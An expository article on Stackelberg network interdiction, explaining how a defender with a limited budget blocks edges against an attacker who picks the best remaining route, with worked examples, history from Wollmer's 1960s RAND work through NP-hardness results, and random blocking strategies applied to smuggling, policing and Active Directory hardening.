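# Stackelberg network interdiction: how a defender spends a blocking budget against an attacker who picks the route

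## The game: entry points, a target and a budget of blocks

Network interdiction is a branch of operations research that studies how to spend limited resources on blocking or slowing the edges of a network that an opponent will use. The opponent may be a smuggler on a road network, a fugitive leaving a city, or an intruder moving from account to account inside a company's computers. The defender has a budget that covers only some of the edges. The attacker sees what the defender has blocked and then picks the best remaining route to a target. Games in which one player commits and the other sees the commitment before replying are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Military researchers built the first interdiction models in the 1960s, and many recent models concern access rights in Windows networks.

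*Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) defines interdiction as an attack on an edge that destroys it or increases its effective length, so in the military papers the side that blocks is often called the attacker. Security papers reverse these labels, so the defender blocks and the attacker travels.

### The network and the budget

A directed graph has a set V of nodes and a set E of edges, each running one way from one node to another. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe modelled the roads of Mumbai as a directed graph in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (2013), with 9,503 intersections as nodes and 20,416 streets as edges. In a graph of a Windows network, the nodes are user accounts, computers and security groups, and an edge from A to B means that an intruder who controls A can get to B. The edges in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active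 Directory Security Hardening* (2026) include local administrator rights, group membership, remote desktop permission, and user sessions left running on a computer.

The attacker can start from any entry node, such as a landing spot on the Mumbai coast or the company account of someone who might fall for a phishing email. One node is the target. Where a real network has several equally valuable targets, modellers merge them into one. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this with the administrator accounts of a Windows domain. Merging would not work for Jain and colleagues, whose targets differ in value to the attacker.

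The defender may block only the edges in a subset K of E, the blockable edges, because an organisation needs some of its access rights for daily work and cannot revoke those. The budget b is the maximum number of blockable edges the defender can block. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an administrator needs an hour to audit and remove one access right and the company sets aside one eight-hour day, so b = 8. Other models, such as the one in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026), specify how much of the budget each edge uses when blocked and cap the total. Counting edges is the special case in which every edge uses one unit.

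A block can take many forms, the simplest being a closed road. The Mumbai police have set up road checkpoints since the terrorist attacks of 2008, and Jain and colleagues treat a route as stopped if it crosses any street with a checkpoint. Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, studies radiation detectors placed at border crossings to catch smugglers of nuclear material. In a Windows network, the defender blocks an edge by revoking an access right or monitoring it. Checkpoints and detectors can miss people, so in Nehme's model a detector lowers the attacker's probability of getting through an edge, but not necessarily to zero. The basic game assumes that no one gets through a blocked edge.

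A small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has two entry nodes, E1 and E2, two intermediate nodes, M and N, and a target T. Each of its five edges has a success rate, which is the probability that an attacker who tries the edge gets across:

| Edge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| E1→M | 0.9 |
| M→T | 0.8 |
| E1→N | 0.8 |
| N→T | 0.7 |
| E2→N | 0.9 |

The defender can block any of the five edges. A route's success rate is the product of the success rates of its edges, because the attacker must cross all of them. There are only three routes. E1→M→T succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, E1→N→T with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and E2→N→T with 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

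Multiplying is valid only if the outcomes on different edges are independent, which Nehme states as an assumption. If, for example, an alarm on one road puts the guards on the next road on alert, the true chance of getting through is lower than the product.

### The order of play

The defender moves first and chooses a set B of at most b blockable edges. The attacker sees B, then chooses an entry node and a route from it to the target that uses no edge in B. The attacker's best response to B is the unblocked route with the highest success rate. With nothing blocked in the small network, the best response is E1→M→T, with a success rate of 0.72. If the defender blocks M→T, the best response becomes E2→N→T, with a success rate of 0.63.

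Real attackers vary in how much they can see. Inside a Windows network the assumption is close to literally true, because an intruder can collect the network's edges with a scanning tool called SharpHound, as Guo and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper. The smugglers in Hartmann and Naghizadeh's *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) can watch for new checkpoints and patrols before they set out, but they have only estimates of how risky the roads were to begin with. Nehme also analyses a game in which both sides choose at the same time, and another in which the smuggler sees only some of the detectors.

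The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. *MLN-EIGS* (2026) models police units trying to intercept a fugitive on a road network. The defender's payoff is one if the police intercept the fugitive and zero otherwise, so the defender's expected payoff is the probability of interception. The attacker's expected payoff is the probability of escape, and the two probabilities always add up to one.

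This makes the defender's planning simpler than in most games. If a plan holds the attacker's best route to a success rate of 0.63, an attacker who misreads the map or prefers a familiar road will take a route with a success rate of 0.63 or less. Ties between routes don't matter either, because routes that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. Neither point holds in general when the two sides value outcomes differently.

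Moving first is never an advantage here, and it can be a heavy cost. Nehme describes research on defending sites against terrorists in which a defender could gain by revealing the defences, but this can happen only when the game is not zero-sum. The proof for the zero-sum case is short. Write f(B, r) for the success rate of route r when the defender has blocked B, with f = 0 if r uses an edge in B. Let B₁ be the defender's best plan when the defender moves first, and r₁ the attacker's best response to it. Now reverse the order: let r₂ be the best route for an attacker who has to announce it in advance, and B₂ the defender's best reply to that announcement. Then

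f(B₁, r₁) ≥ f(B₁, r₂) ≥ f(B₂, r₂).

The left inequality holds because r₁ is the best reply to B₁, so r₂ cannot beat it. The right one holds because B₂ is the best reply to r₂, so B₁ cannot hold r₂ to a lower value. The attacker therefore does at least as well moving second as moving first.

In the small network with a budget of one block, an attacker who moves second gets through with probability 0.63. If the attacker had to announce a route first, the defender could stop the attack with one block on that route.

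### From products to lengths

The attacker's problem is to find the route with the largest product of success rates. This is easy to do by hand with three routes, but the number of routes grows very quickly with the size of the network. Jain and colleagues put it on the order of 10¹⁸ for a graph of 20 nodes in which every pair is connected. Logarithms make it possible to find the best route without listing them all.

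The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln(0.9 × 0.8) = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8. The logarithm also rises whenever its argument rises, so the route with the largest product is the route with the largest sum of logarithms. Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative. Putting a minus sign in front makes them zero or positive, and turns the largest sum into the smallest. So give every edge e with success rate p(e) the length

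ℓ(e) = −ln p(e).

An edge that is certain to succeed (p = 1) has length 0, and riskier edges are longer. The route most likely to succeed is therefore the shortest path, the one with the least total length. A route of length L succeeds with probability e^(−L).

In the small network, E1→M and E2→N have length 0.105, M→T and E1→N have length 0.223, and N→T has length 0.357. The routes come out as follows:

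| Route | Success rate | Length |
|---|---|---|
| E1→M→T | 0.72 | 0.329 |
| E2→N→T | 0.63 | 0.462 |
| E1→N→T | 0.56 | 0.580 |

All three routes have two edges, so counting edges cannot show which is best. BloodHound, the best-known tool for mapping Windows attack routes, measures distance in hops, or number of edges. Hops and lengths give the same best route when every edge has the same success rate. If each edge succeeds with probability 0.95, as Guo and colleagues assumed in 2021, a route of x edges succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ, so fewer edges are always better. Their 2022 paper lets success rates differ from edge to edge, and then the route with the fewest hops may not be the best.

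The standard way to find a shortest path is an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It keeps a provisional distance for every node, which is initially zero for the starting node and infinity for all the others. At each step it takes the node with the smallest distance that is not yet final and makes that distance final. It then lowers the provisional distance of any neighbour that can be reached by a shorter route through that node. This works because no length is negative, so a detour through a more distant node cannot shorten a distance that is already final.

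Several entry nodes need one small adjustment, which Jain and colleagues also make: add an artificial starting node with an edge to each real entry node. Give these extra edges length 0 and make them unblockable. On the small network the algorithm runs like this:

1. E1 and E2 both get distance 0, and both become final.
2. Through E1, the distance to M is 0.105 and the distance to N is 0.223. Through E2, the distance to N drops to 0.105.
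3. M becomes final at 0.105, which gives T a provisional distance of 0.329.
4. N becomes final at 0.105. Going through N would put T at 0.462, which is worse, so T keeps 0.329.
5. T becomes final at 0.329. Tracing the steps backwards gives T, M, E1, and e^(−0.329) is 0.72.

*Allocating interdiction effort to catch a smuggler*, a notebook from the open-source optimisation library CVXPY, gives a slightly larger example of the same effect. A smuggler crosses an irregular ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the opposite one. No edge has an evasion probability below about 37%, but these probabilities multiply along a route of many edges, so even on the best route the smuggler gets through undetected only 0.634% of the time. The notebook solves the smuggler's problem with both Dijkstra's algorithm and a linear program, and the answers agree.

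The trick also works for guards at junctions. In *Solving a Stackelberg Game on Transportation Networks in a Dynamic Crime Scenario* (2024), police intercept the attacker at a node with probability P. Every edge leading into that node gets the length −ln(1 − P), so Dijkstra's algorithm finds the escape route with the least chance of interception.

A blocked edge has success rate 0. As p approaches 0, −ln p grows without limit, so a blocked edge has infinite length and no shortest path will use it if there is an alternative. Jain and colleagues give every edge with a checkpoint infinite weight before they run Dijkstra's algorithm.

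A partial block is sometimes as good as a total one. Suppose the defender can make M→T riskier but can't close it. Lowering its success rate from 0.8 to 0.7 brings E1→M→T down to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, level with E2→N→T. Lowering it further gains the defender nothing, because the attacker switches to E2→N→T. Treating one route can reduce the attacker's chance of success by at most the gap between that route and the best route the treatment doesn't affect.

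The same gap matters for the many solvers that represent a removed edge by adding a large finite penalty to its length. Here the penalty on M→T has to be at least about 0.13, the difference between 0.462 and 0.329. Croella and colleagues explain that if the penalty is too small, the computed opponent keeps using an edge that is supposed to be gone, and if it is too large, the bounds that guide the solver become loose and the search slows down.

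### The defender's problem

The defender has to choose B while anticipating the reply. Write R(B) for the set of routes from any entry node to the target that avoid B. The defender's problem is

min over B ⊆ K with |B| ≤ b of [ max over r ∈ R(B) of ∏ p(e) ],

where the product runs over the edges e of the route r, and the maximum counts as 0 if R(B) is empty. The inner maximum is the attacker's best response. The outer minimum is the defender's choice among all plans that fit the budget. In terms of lengths, the signs flip and the defender maximises the length of the shortest remaining path. This is the shortest-path interdiction problem, and anything proved about one version carries over to the other.

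In the small network these are the plans worth looking at:

| Blocked edges | Attacker's best response | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | E1→M→T | 0.72 |
| N→T | E1→M→T | 0.72 |
| M→T | E2→N→T | 0.63 |
| M→T and E2→N | E1→N→T | 0.56 |
| M→T and N→T | none | 0 |

With a budget of one, the best plan is to block M→T, or equally E1→M. N→T looks like the more important edge, since two of the three routes run through it, but blocking it achieves nothing at all. The attacker was never going to use those two routes while E1→M→T was open. To push the success rate below 0.72, the defender has to hit the route that gives 0.72. (If chance picked the entry node and the defender cared about the average over both, N→T would be the better single block.)

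With a budget of two, blocking M→T and N→T stops the attacker completely, and so does blocking E1→M and N→T. Other pairs do much worse. Blocking E1→M and M→T leaves the attacker at 0.63 and wastes a block, because either one alone closes the route E1→M→T. Three of the ten possible pairs leave that route open, so the attacker stays at 0.72, the same as with no blocks.

Some edges may be off limits to the defender. If the organisation needs both E1→M and M→T, the route E1→M→T stays open whatever the budget, and the attacker's success rate never falls below 0.72. Guo and colleagues give a milder case in their 2022 paper, where three entry nodes all reach the target through one last edge that the defender cannot block. With two blocks, the defender does best to shut out the two entry nodes with the strongest routes, which leaves the attacker the weakest route, with a success rate of 0.76.

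### Cuts, random blocking and hardness

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from any entry node to the target. In the small network, {M→T, N→T} is a cut. No single edge is a cut, because the routes E1→M→T and E2→N→T share no edge. If the budget covers a cut made of blockable edges, the defender should block it, and the success rate is 0. Standard methods find the smallest cut easily, even in large networks. Some interdiction models exclude cuts from the start. For example, Croella and colleagues assume that no removal within the budget disconnects an origin from its destination, since otherwise some of the distances they add up would be infinite. The interesting cases of the success-rate game are also those where the budget is too small for a cut and the defender has to decide which routes to leave open.

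All the plans so far use pure blocking, in which the defender picks a fixed set of edges and the attacker sees it. Under mixed blocking, the defender draws the set at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Let B(e) be the probability that edge e is blocked. Guo and colleagues require these probabilities to add up to at most b, and multiply each edge's success rate p(e) by 1 − B(e). The length of an edge then becomes −ln p(e) − ln(1 − B(e)), so the attacker still faces an ordinary shortest-path problem. Randomising can hold the attacker to a lower success rate than any fixed plan with the same budget.

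A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. The attacker's half of the game is easy, but the defender's problem is NP-hard even with one entry node and one target. Trying every plan is impractical beyond very small networks. In the 20-node graph of Jain and colleagues, which has 190 edges, there are about two billion ways to place five blocks. Guo and colleagues prove that both pure and mixed blocking stay NP-hard even when no attack path exceeds a fixed length. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the networks that defenders actually have to protect, which may look much like trees, might still allow exact answers in reasonable time.

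## 1964 to 1995: from slowing routes to removing edges

The earliest interdiction models dealt with an army's supply lines rather than a single traveller's route. They represented the supply lines as a network in which every edge has a capacity, the most it can carry in a day, and the defender tried to reduce the total that could still get through. As before, the defender is the side that removes edges, even when that side is bombing the supply lines.

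### Reducing the flow of supplies

In 1963 Richard Wollmer wrote a memorandum on the most vital link in a railway network for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Removing Arcs from a Network* (1964), he generalized the question, asking which n edges (older papers call them arcs) would reduce the maximum flow the most if removed. The maximum flow is the largest amount per day that can travel from a source to a destination without exceeding any edge's capacity. By a theorem of Ford and Fulkerson, it equals the smallest total capacity of any cut, a set of edges whose removal disconnects the source from the destination.

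Suppose five parallel roads run from a depot to a river town, each carrying 2 tons a day, and two bridges run from the town to the front, each carrying 9. The roads can carry 10 tons together and the bridges 18, so the flow is 10. The best single edge to remove is a road, which leaves 8 tons, since removing a bridge leaves 9. The best pair to remove is the two bridges, which leaves nothing, while removing two roads leaves 6. So the best pair does not include the best single edge, and neither bridge belongs to the cut that limited the original flow.

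Wollmer found which roads to remove by building a second network from the map. It has a point in every region that the roads enclose, plus one above the road network and one below it. Wherever a road separates two regions, a new edge joins their points, with a length equal to the road's capacity. Any route from the top point to the bottom point crosses a set of roads that forms a cut, and the route's length is the cut's capacity. Removing a road sets the length of its matching edge to zero, so the task is to find the shortest route from top to bottom when up to n edges can have their length set to zero.

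An extension of the usual shortest-path method solves this. For every point a and every number i from 0 to n, let L(a, i) be the length of the shortest route to a that uses at most i free edges. The last step of that route comes from some neighbouring point c, and it is either paid for or free, so

L(a, i) = min over neighbours c of { L(c, i) + length of the edge from c to a, L(c, i−1) }.

In the example, a route across the roads costs 10 and one across the bridges costs 18. With two free edges, the road route costs 6 and the bridge route costs 0.

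This works quickly because the choice of free edges and the choice of route both make the route shorter. In the shortest-path game of the previous section, by contrast, the defender lengthens the route that the attacker tries to shorten. Wollmer's method also requires a map that someone can draw with roads crossing only at junctions, even after adding one line out of the source and another out of the destination.

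For networks that don't meet this condition, Ratliff, Sicilia and Lubore proved in 1975, in *Finding the n Most Vital Links in Flow Networks*, that the best n edges to remove are the n largest edges of one particular cut, but that cut is hard to find. Derbes (1997), in *Efficiently Interdicting a Time-Expanded Transshipment Network*, reports a 1993 proof by Kevin Wood that flow interdiction is NP-complete. The problem remains NP-complete on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing edges, if some edges cost more to remove than others, and on general networks even if every removal costs the same.

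Derbes got good answers by penalizing each removal instead of enforcing the budget. For any fixed penalty, the problem is an ordinary maximum-flow computation in which an edge's capacity is the smaller of its real capacity and the penalty for removing it. The method then raises or lowers the penalty until the removals fit the budget. It found optimal plans for seven of twelve test networks, and the largest, with 400 nodes and 1,519 edges, took 31 seconds. It can fail when edges are identical. If five equal edges run side by side and the budget covers three, every penalty leads to removing all five or none. Derbes avoided this by adding a tiny random amount to each capacity.

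Bombing rarely destroys a road for good, so other researchers modeled partial damage. Mustin's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network* (1967), covers a planner with a limited number of sorties who must choose the targets and how many sorties to send against each. McMasters and Mustin published an algorithm for the problem in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network* (1970), assuming that each unit of effort removes the same amount of capacity. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner also studied flow networks in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network* (1971).

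*Interdiction of a Transportation Network* (Preston, 1972) allowed for diminishing returns from bombing. In its model, k aircraft reduce an edge's capacity to l + w·e^(−βk), where l is the part that bombing cannot destroy, w is the vulnerable part and β measures how easily the vulnerable part is destroyed. All the aircraft should go to a single cut, because the cut with the least capacity after the strike limits the flow, and moving aircraft there from elsewhere would lower that limit further.

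Preston also warned against the natural rule of adding aircraft until the next one achieves less than it costs, because the gains can rise again when a different cut starts to limit the flow. In the example of the roads and bridges, the first removal reduces the flow by 2 tons and the second by 8, so a planner who judged 2 tons not worth the trouble would miss the 8-ton reduction.

### One traveller instead of a flow

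Flow models are of little use against someone who needs only one open route. Removing four of the five roads cuts the supply flow from 10 tons to 2, but a lone smuggler takes the fifth road and loses no time. RAND faced this problem with guerrilla fighters. Wollmer (1968), in *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks*, explains that infiltrators need so few supplies that bombardment could never push a network's capacity below their needs.

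Wollmer therefore replaced capacities with probabilities. An interceptor stations forces on the network. The infiltrator knows the interceptor's strategy, but may not know where a force is at any moment, and takes the path with the best chance of getting through. This is the success-rate objective of the previous section in military terms. Each probability could combine several factors. If the interceptor has a 0.8 chance of reaching a junction first, then a 0.9 chance of detecting the infiltrator and a 0.7 chance of winning the fight, the chance of stopping the infiltrator there is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

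### Dividing a budget of delay

In the late 1970s, two papers studied a traveller who takes the shortest route and a defender who pays to make edges longer. *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* (Fulkerson and Harding, 1977) studied how to make the shortest path as long as possible with a given budget. *A problem in network interdiction* (Golden, 1978) instead studied how to raise the shortest path to at least a chosen length τ at the lowest cost.

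Both papers assume that the cost of lengthening an edge is proportional to the length added. Let c(e) be the original length of edge e, r(e) the cost of adding one unit of length to it, x(e) the length added and b the budget. The defender can add any amount, including fractions. Give every node v a number d(v), and let S be the starting node and T the target. Fulkerson and Harding's problem is then to

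maximise d(T) − d(S)

subject to

- d(v) − d(u) ≤ c(e) + x(e) for every edge e from u to v,
- the sum of r(e)·x(e) over all edges ≤ b,
- x(e) ≥ 0 for every edge.

The first set of constraints replaces an explicit shortest-path calculation. Adding the constraints along any route from S to T cancels the numbers for the nodes in between and leaves d(T) − d(S) ≤ the length of that route, so d(T) − d(S) cannot exceed the length of the shortest route. It can equal that length, because setting each d(v) to the true distance from S satisfies every constraint. The defender's maximisation therefore includes the attacker's choice. Every term is a constant multiple of an unknown, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even at large sizes. Golden's version uses the same unknowns, but minimises the total cost and requires d(T) − d(S) ≥ τ.

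Both papers show that the problem reduces to a minimum-cost flow, the task of shipping goods from S to T as cheaply as possible when every edge has a price per unit and a capacity. The edge's length c(e) plays the part of the price, and the cost of delay r(e) plays the part of the capacity. Let C(v) be the cheapest cost of shipping v units. Now suppose the defender spends b and raises the shortest path to length L. Every unit shipped must travel at least L, so the shipment costs at least L·v in the lengthened network. The delays add at most b to the original cost C(v), because no edge carries more than r(e) units. So L·v ≤ C(v) + b for every v, and the theory of linear programming guarantees that the best L reaches this bound:

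L = min over v > 0 of (b + C(v)) / v.

Take two parallel routes of length 4 and 6, where one unit of budget adds one unit of length to either route. The budget is 4. These are some of the ways to divide it:

| Spent on the route of length 4 | Spent on the route of length 6 | Final lengths | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 and 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 and 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 and 7 | 7 |

The formula gives the same answer. Shipping one unit costs 4 and shipping two costs 10, so the bounds are (4 + 4)/1 = 8 and (4 + 10)/2 = 7, and the smaller one applies.

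The routes end up equal in length because the attacker takes the shorter one. If the final lengths were 8 and 6, the last two units on the first route would have had no effect, and moving one of them to the second route would raise the shortest path to 7. In 1968 Wollmer applied similar reasoning to the placement of forces. Extra effort lowers the infiltrator's best chance of getting through only if it falls on a set of places that together intersect every best path. An efficient plan keeps all of those places on best paths, since otherwise some of the effort could move to a place where it would help lower that chance.

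The defender spends only on routes shorter than the final length. A third route of length 9 would get none of the budget, because the attacker has no reason to take it while the other two have length 7. Each unit of budget also adds less to the shortest path as more routes tie for shortest. The first 2 units lengthen the short route from 4 to 6, and each adds one to the shortest path. After that, each unit is split between two routes and adds only a half. Once the third route also ties, after 8 units, each further unit adds a third.

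The same arithmetic works for success rates, with −ln p as the length of an edge. In the small network of the previous section, the routes E1→M→T and E2→N→T have lengths 0.329 and 0.462. Suppose the defender can add 0.3 of length in total, and each unit of length uses the same amount of budget on every edge. The defender adds the first 0.133 to M→T, which makes the two routes equally long, and splits the rest between M→T and N→T, about 0.083 each. Both edges into the target then have a success rate of 0.644, and the attacker's best chance drops from 0.72 to 0.58. The third route, E1→N→T, also uses N→T, so it gets longer without using any more of the budget.

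This model suits a defender who can add delay in small amounts, with extra patrols or slower inspections. Other defenses are all or nothing, such as closing a bridge or revoking an access right. When x(e) can take only two values, the linear program no longer solves the defender's problem.

### Removing whole edges

Corley and Sha introduced the removal version in 1982. The k most vital arcs of a network are the k edges whose removal most lengthens the shortest path between two given nodes. Finding them is the defender's problem from the previous section, with a budget of k and every edge blockable.

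The problem is easy when the defender can remove only one edge (k = 1). Removing an edge that is not on the current shortest path changes nothing, so the defender only needs to consider the edges of one shortest path, which number fewer than the nodes. The defender can remove each in turn, rerun Dijkstra's algorithm, and choose the edge whose removal makes the shortest path longest. Malik, Mittal and Gupta gave a faster method in *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* (1989), which finds the single most vital edge in no more time, in order of magnitude, than one run of Dijkstra's algorithm.

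In networks whose edges run both ways, the saving comes from reusing distances. The method first computes the distance of every node from the start and to the target. Removing one edge of the shortest path splits the tree of shortest paths from the start into two parts, one containing the start and the other containing the target. The best replacement route crosses from the first part to the second over some other edge. Its length is the distance from the start to the near end of that edge, plus the edge's length, plus the distance from the far end to the target. These numbers are already known, so the method doesn't have to search the network again for each edge it considers removing.

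Malik and colleagues also proposed an exact method for removing k edges, but it contained an error. The shortcut for choosing one edge does not extend to several, because the effect of removing several edges is not the sum of their individual effects. If two shortest routes tie and share no edge, removing any single edge does not lengthen the shortest route, but removing one from each may lengthen it a lot. A method that ranks edges by their individual effects would score them all zero.

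Greedy blocking, which spends the budget one edge at a time on whatever helps most at that moment, has the same problem. *Prioritizing Interdictions on a Shortest Path Network* (Summerhill, 2015) gives a seven-node example in which a defender lengthens one edge now and another later. The best first move raises the shortest path length to 6, but no second move then raises it further. A different first move raises it only to 4, but the right second move then raises it to 9. The defender cares about the average over both periods, since smugglers may cross before the second detector arrives, and by that measure the second plan is only slightly better, at 6.5 versus 6.

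Ball, Golden and Vohra gave each edge its own removal cost in *Finding the most vital arcs in a network* (1989), set a total budget and proved the problem NP-hard. A simple chain of stages shows how unequal costs alone can make the problem this hard. Each stage has a fast road and a slow road, and the defender can remove only the fast one. Removing it at stage i costs w(i) and delays the attacker by g(i). Choosing removals that give the greatest total delay within the budget is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem in which you pack the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit.

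If every removal cost the same, the chain would be trivial, since the defender would choose the k stages with the greatest delays. Any hardness that remains with equal costs must come from how routes overlap.

### The 1995 hardness result

Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber (1995), in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*, proved that finding the k most vital arcs is NP-hard even when every edge has length 1 and the budget is a limit on the number of edges removed. The result holds for directed and undirected networks, and also for removing nodes instead of edges.

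One way to prove that the directed case is NP-hard starts from vertex cover, another standard NP-hard problem. Given a railway map with n towns, some joined by direct lines, the problem is to decide whether k towns can be chosen so that every line has a chosen town at one or both ends. The proof turns any such map into an interdiction problem, so a fast method for interdiction would also solve vertex cover.

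Number the towns from 1 to n and build a network like this:

1. For each town i, create two nodes, in(i) and out(i), and an edge of length 0 from in(i) to out(i). Call this edge gate i.
2. Add an edge of length i from the entry node to in(i), and an edge of length n − i from out(i) to the target.
3. For each railway line between towns i and j, with i < j, add an edge of length j − i − 1 from out(i) to in(j).

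Suppose for now that the defender can block only gates. A route through a single gate has length i + (n − i) = n. A route that passes through gate i, follows a railway line and passes through gate j has length i + (j − i − 1) + (n − j) = n − 1, and each further line on a route shortens it by another unit. To keep the attacker at length n or more, the defender must therefore block the gate of at least one town on every line. So k towns can cover the map exactly when the best plan with k blocks leaves a shortest path of length n or more.

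With three towns and lines 1–2 and 2–3, a route through one gate has length 3, a route through the gates of two joined towns has length 2, and a route through all three gates has length 1. Blocking gate 2 raises the shortest path to 3. Blocking gate 1 leaves the route through gates 2 and 3, with length 2. If a line also joins towns 1 and 3, no single block raises the shortest path to 3, because the two gates left open always belong to joined towns.

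The theorem lets the defender remove any edge and gives every edge length 1, so two steps remain. First, we replace every edge except the gates with k + 1 parallel copies. A budget of k can't remove all the copies of an edge, so only removing gates can help the defender. Second, we change the lengths to 1 for a gate, 3i for the edge into town i, 3(j − i) − 2 for a railway line from town i to town j, and 3(n − i) + 1 for the edge from town i to the target. Routes through one gate now have length 3n + 2 and routes through two joined towns have length 3n + 1, so the argument still holds. We then replace each edge of length m with a chain of m edges of length 1. The network stays small enough for the translation to be fast.

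### When the budget covers a cut

The problem is no longer hard if the defender's budget b is large enough to cut every route to the target. A maximum-flow computation shows whether such a cut exists and which edges it contains. Each blockable edge gets a capacity of 1 and each unblockable edge a capacity of b + 1. An artificial start node connects to every entry node through edges of capacity b + 1. If the maximum flow from this node to the target is at most b, the minimum cut contains only blockable edges and fits the budget. If the flow is larger, no cut fits the budget. If edges have different removal costs, those costs replace the capacities of 1.

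The standard method for maximum flow finds a route with spare capacity, sends as much flow as possible along it and repeats. Later routes can cancel earlier flow by running backwards along it. When no route with spare capacity is left, the nodes that can still be reached from the start form one side of the minimum cut, and the defender blocks the edges leading out of that side. The defender can stop the calculation as soon as the flow exceeds b, because every cut must then exceed b too.

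In the small network the maximum flow is 2, the size of the cut {M→T, N→T}. If the defender cannot block N→T, the maximum flow rises to 3, because they must then block M→T and both edges into N.

A defender whose budget doesn't cover a whole cut should not simply block part of one, because a single attacker needs only one good route. In the small network, blocking N→T alone, which is half of a smallest cut, achieves nothing. In flow interdiction, part of a cut does give part of the benefit, because removing each edge of a minimum cut reduces the flow by that edge's full capacity.

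The same computation can show whether a small budget is enough to lengthen the attacker's route. The defender first keeps only the edges that lie on some shortest path. An edge from u to v qualifies if the distance from the start to u, plus the edge's length, plus the distance from v to the target equals the length of the shortest path. The defender then finds the cheapest cut of this smaller network. If the cut costs more than the budget, at least one shortest path survives any plan within the budget, so the attacker's route gets no longer. If the budget covers the cut, blocking it always lengthens the route, although another plan at the same cost may lengthen it more.

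## Since 1995: blocking at random

All the plans so far have been fixed, and the attacker has seen them before choosing a route. That fits bombing, because a destroyed bridge is hard to hide and the damage can't be moved to another bridge the next day. Police can move a checkpoint overnight. *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) describes the 39 tactical checkpoints that the US Border Patrol had near the Mexican border in 2009. The Border Patrol had enough staff and dogs to run only a few of them, and it could change which ones from day to day. Smugglers watched the checkpoints and adjusted their plans.

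A defender in this position can use mixed blocking and draw each day's blocks at random, so that watching reveals only the probabilities.

### One hidden block in the small network

In the small network with entry nodes E1 and E2, the best fixed block is on M→T and leaves the attacker a success rate of 0.63. Suppose the defender instead blocks M→T with probability q and N→T the rest of the time. The route E1→M→T then succeeds with probability 0.72(1 − q), and E2→N→T with 0.63q. Raising q weakens one route and strengthens the other, so the defender does best where they are equal:

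0.72(1 − q) = 0.63q, which gives q = 0.72/1.35 = 0.533.

Each of these routes is then worth 0.336 to the attacker, a little over half of 0.63. The remaining route, E1→N→T, is worth 0.56 × 0.533 = 0.299.

No other random plan does better, because the attacker can also choose at random, taking E1→M→T with probability 0.467 and E2→N→T with probability 0.533. The two routes share no edge, so one block stops at most one of them. If it stops E1→M→T, the attacker still gets through with probability 0.533 × 0.63 = 0.336. If it stops E2→N→T, the probability is 0.467 × 0.72, which is also 0.336.

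N→T was useless as a fixed block, but it gets 47% of the defender's effort when the defender blocks at random. As with Fulkerson and Harding's delays, the defender would need to put no effort into a route that is already bad enough for the attacker, such as a separate road into T with a success rate of 0.3.

The gain disappears if the attacker learns which edge is blocked. The attacker then takes E2→N→T when the block is on M→T and E1→M→T when it is on N→T, and gets through with probability 0.533 × 0.63 + 0.467 × 0.72 = 0.672, which is worse for the defender than the fixed block. Researchers have studied random blocking in Windows networks since 2022. For the same reason, it probably suits hidden monitoring better than revoking access rights, because an intruder's scan can reveal which rights are revoked.

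### One inspector, one edge

In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) solved a game of this kind for networks of any size. An inspector sets up on one edge, and an evader chooses a path through the network. If the evader's path crosses the inspector's edge e, the inspector detects the evader with probability q(e). The evader crosses all other edges undetected. Washburn and Wood, both at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had in mind American and allied forces trying to stop drugs on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

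Let s(e) be the probability that the inspector chooses edge e. The inspector is in only one place at a time, so the chances of detection along a route simply add up:

chance of detection on route r = sum of s(e)·q(e) over the edges of r.

So s(e)·q(e) behaves like a length, and the inspector wants to make the evader's shortest route as long as possible. One unit of length on edge e takes 1/q(e) of the inspector's time, and the total time is 1. This is Fulkerson and Harding's problem of dividing a budget of delay, with all the original lengths equal to zero, a budget of 1 and a cost of 1/q(e) per unit of length on each edge. Their formula for the longest achievable shortest path was the minimum of (b + C(v))/v over all shipments v, where C(v) is the cost of shipping v units. Shipping costs nothing when every original length is zero, so the minimum is at the largest possible shipment:

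best chance of detection = 1/F,

where F is the maximum flow from start to target when each edge has capacity 1/q(e).

The maximum-flow computation also gives both players their strategies. The inspector finds a minimum cut, whose edge capacities add up to F, and inspects one of its edges, choosing edge e with probability s(e) = 1/(q(e)·F). Every route crosses the cut, and at each crossing the inspector detects the evader with probability s(e)·q(e) = 1/F. The evader splits the maximum flow into routes and takes each route with probability proportional to its flow. Edge e carries at most 1/q(e) of the F units, so the evader uses it with probability at most 1/(q(e)·F), and an inspector waiting there succeeds with probability at most 1/F.

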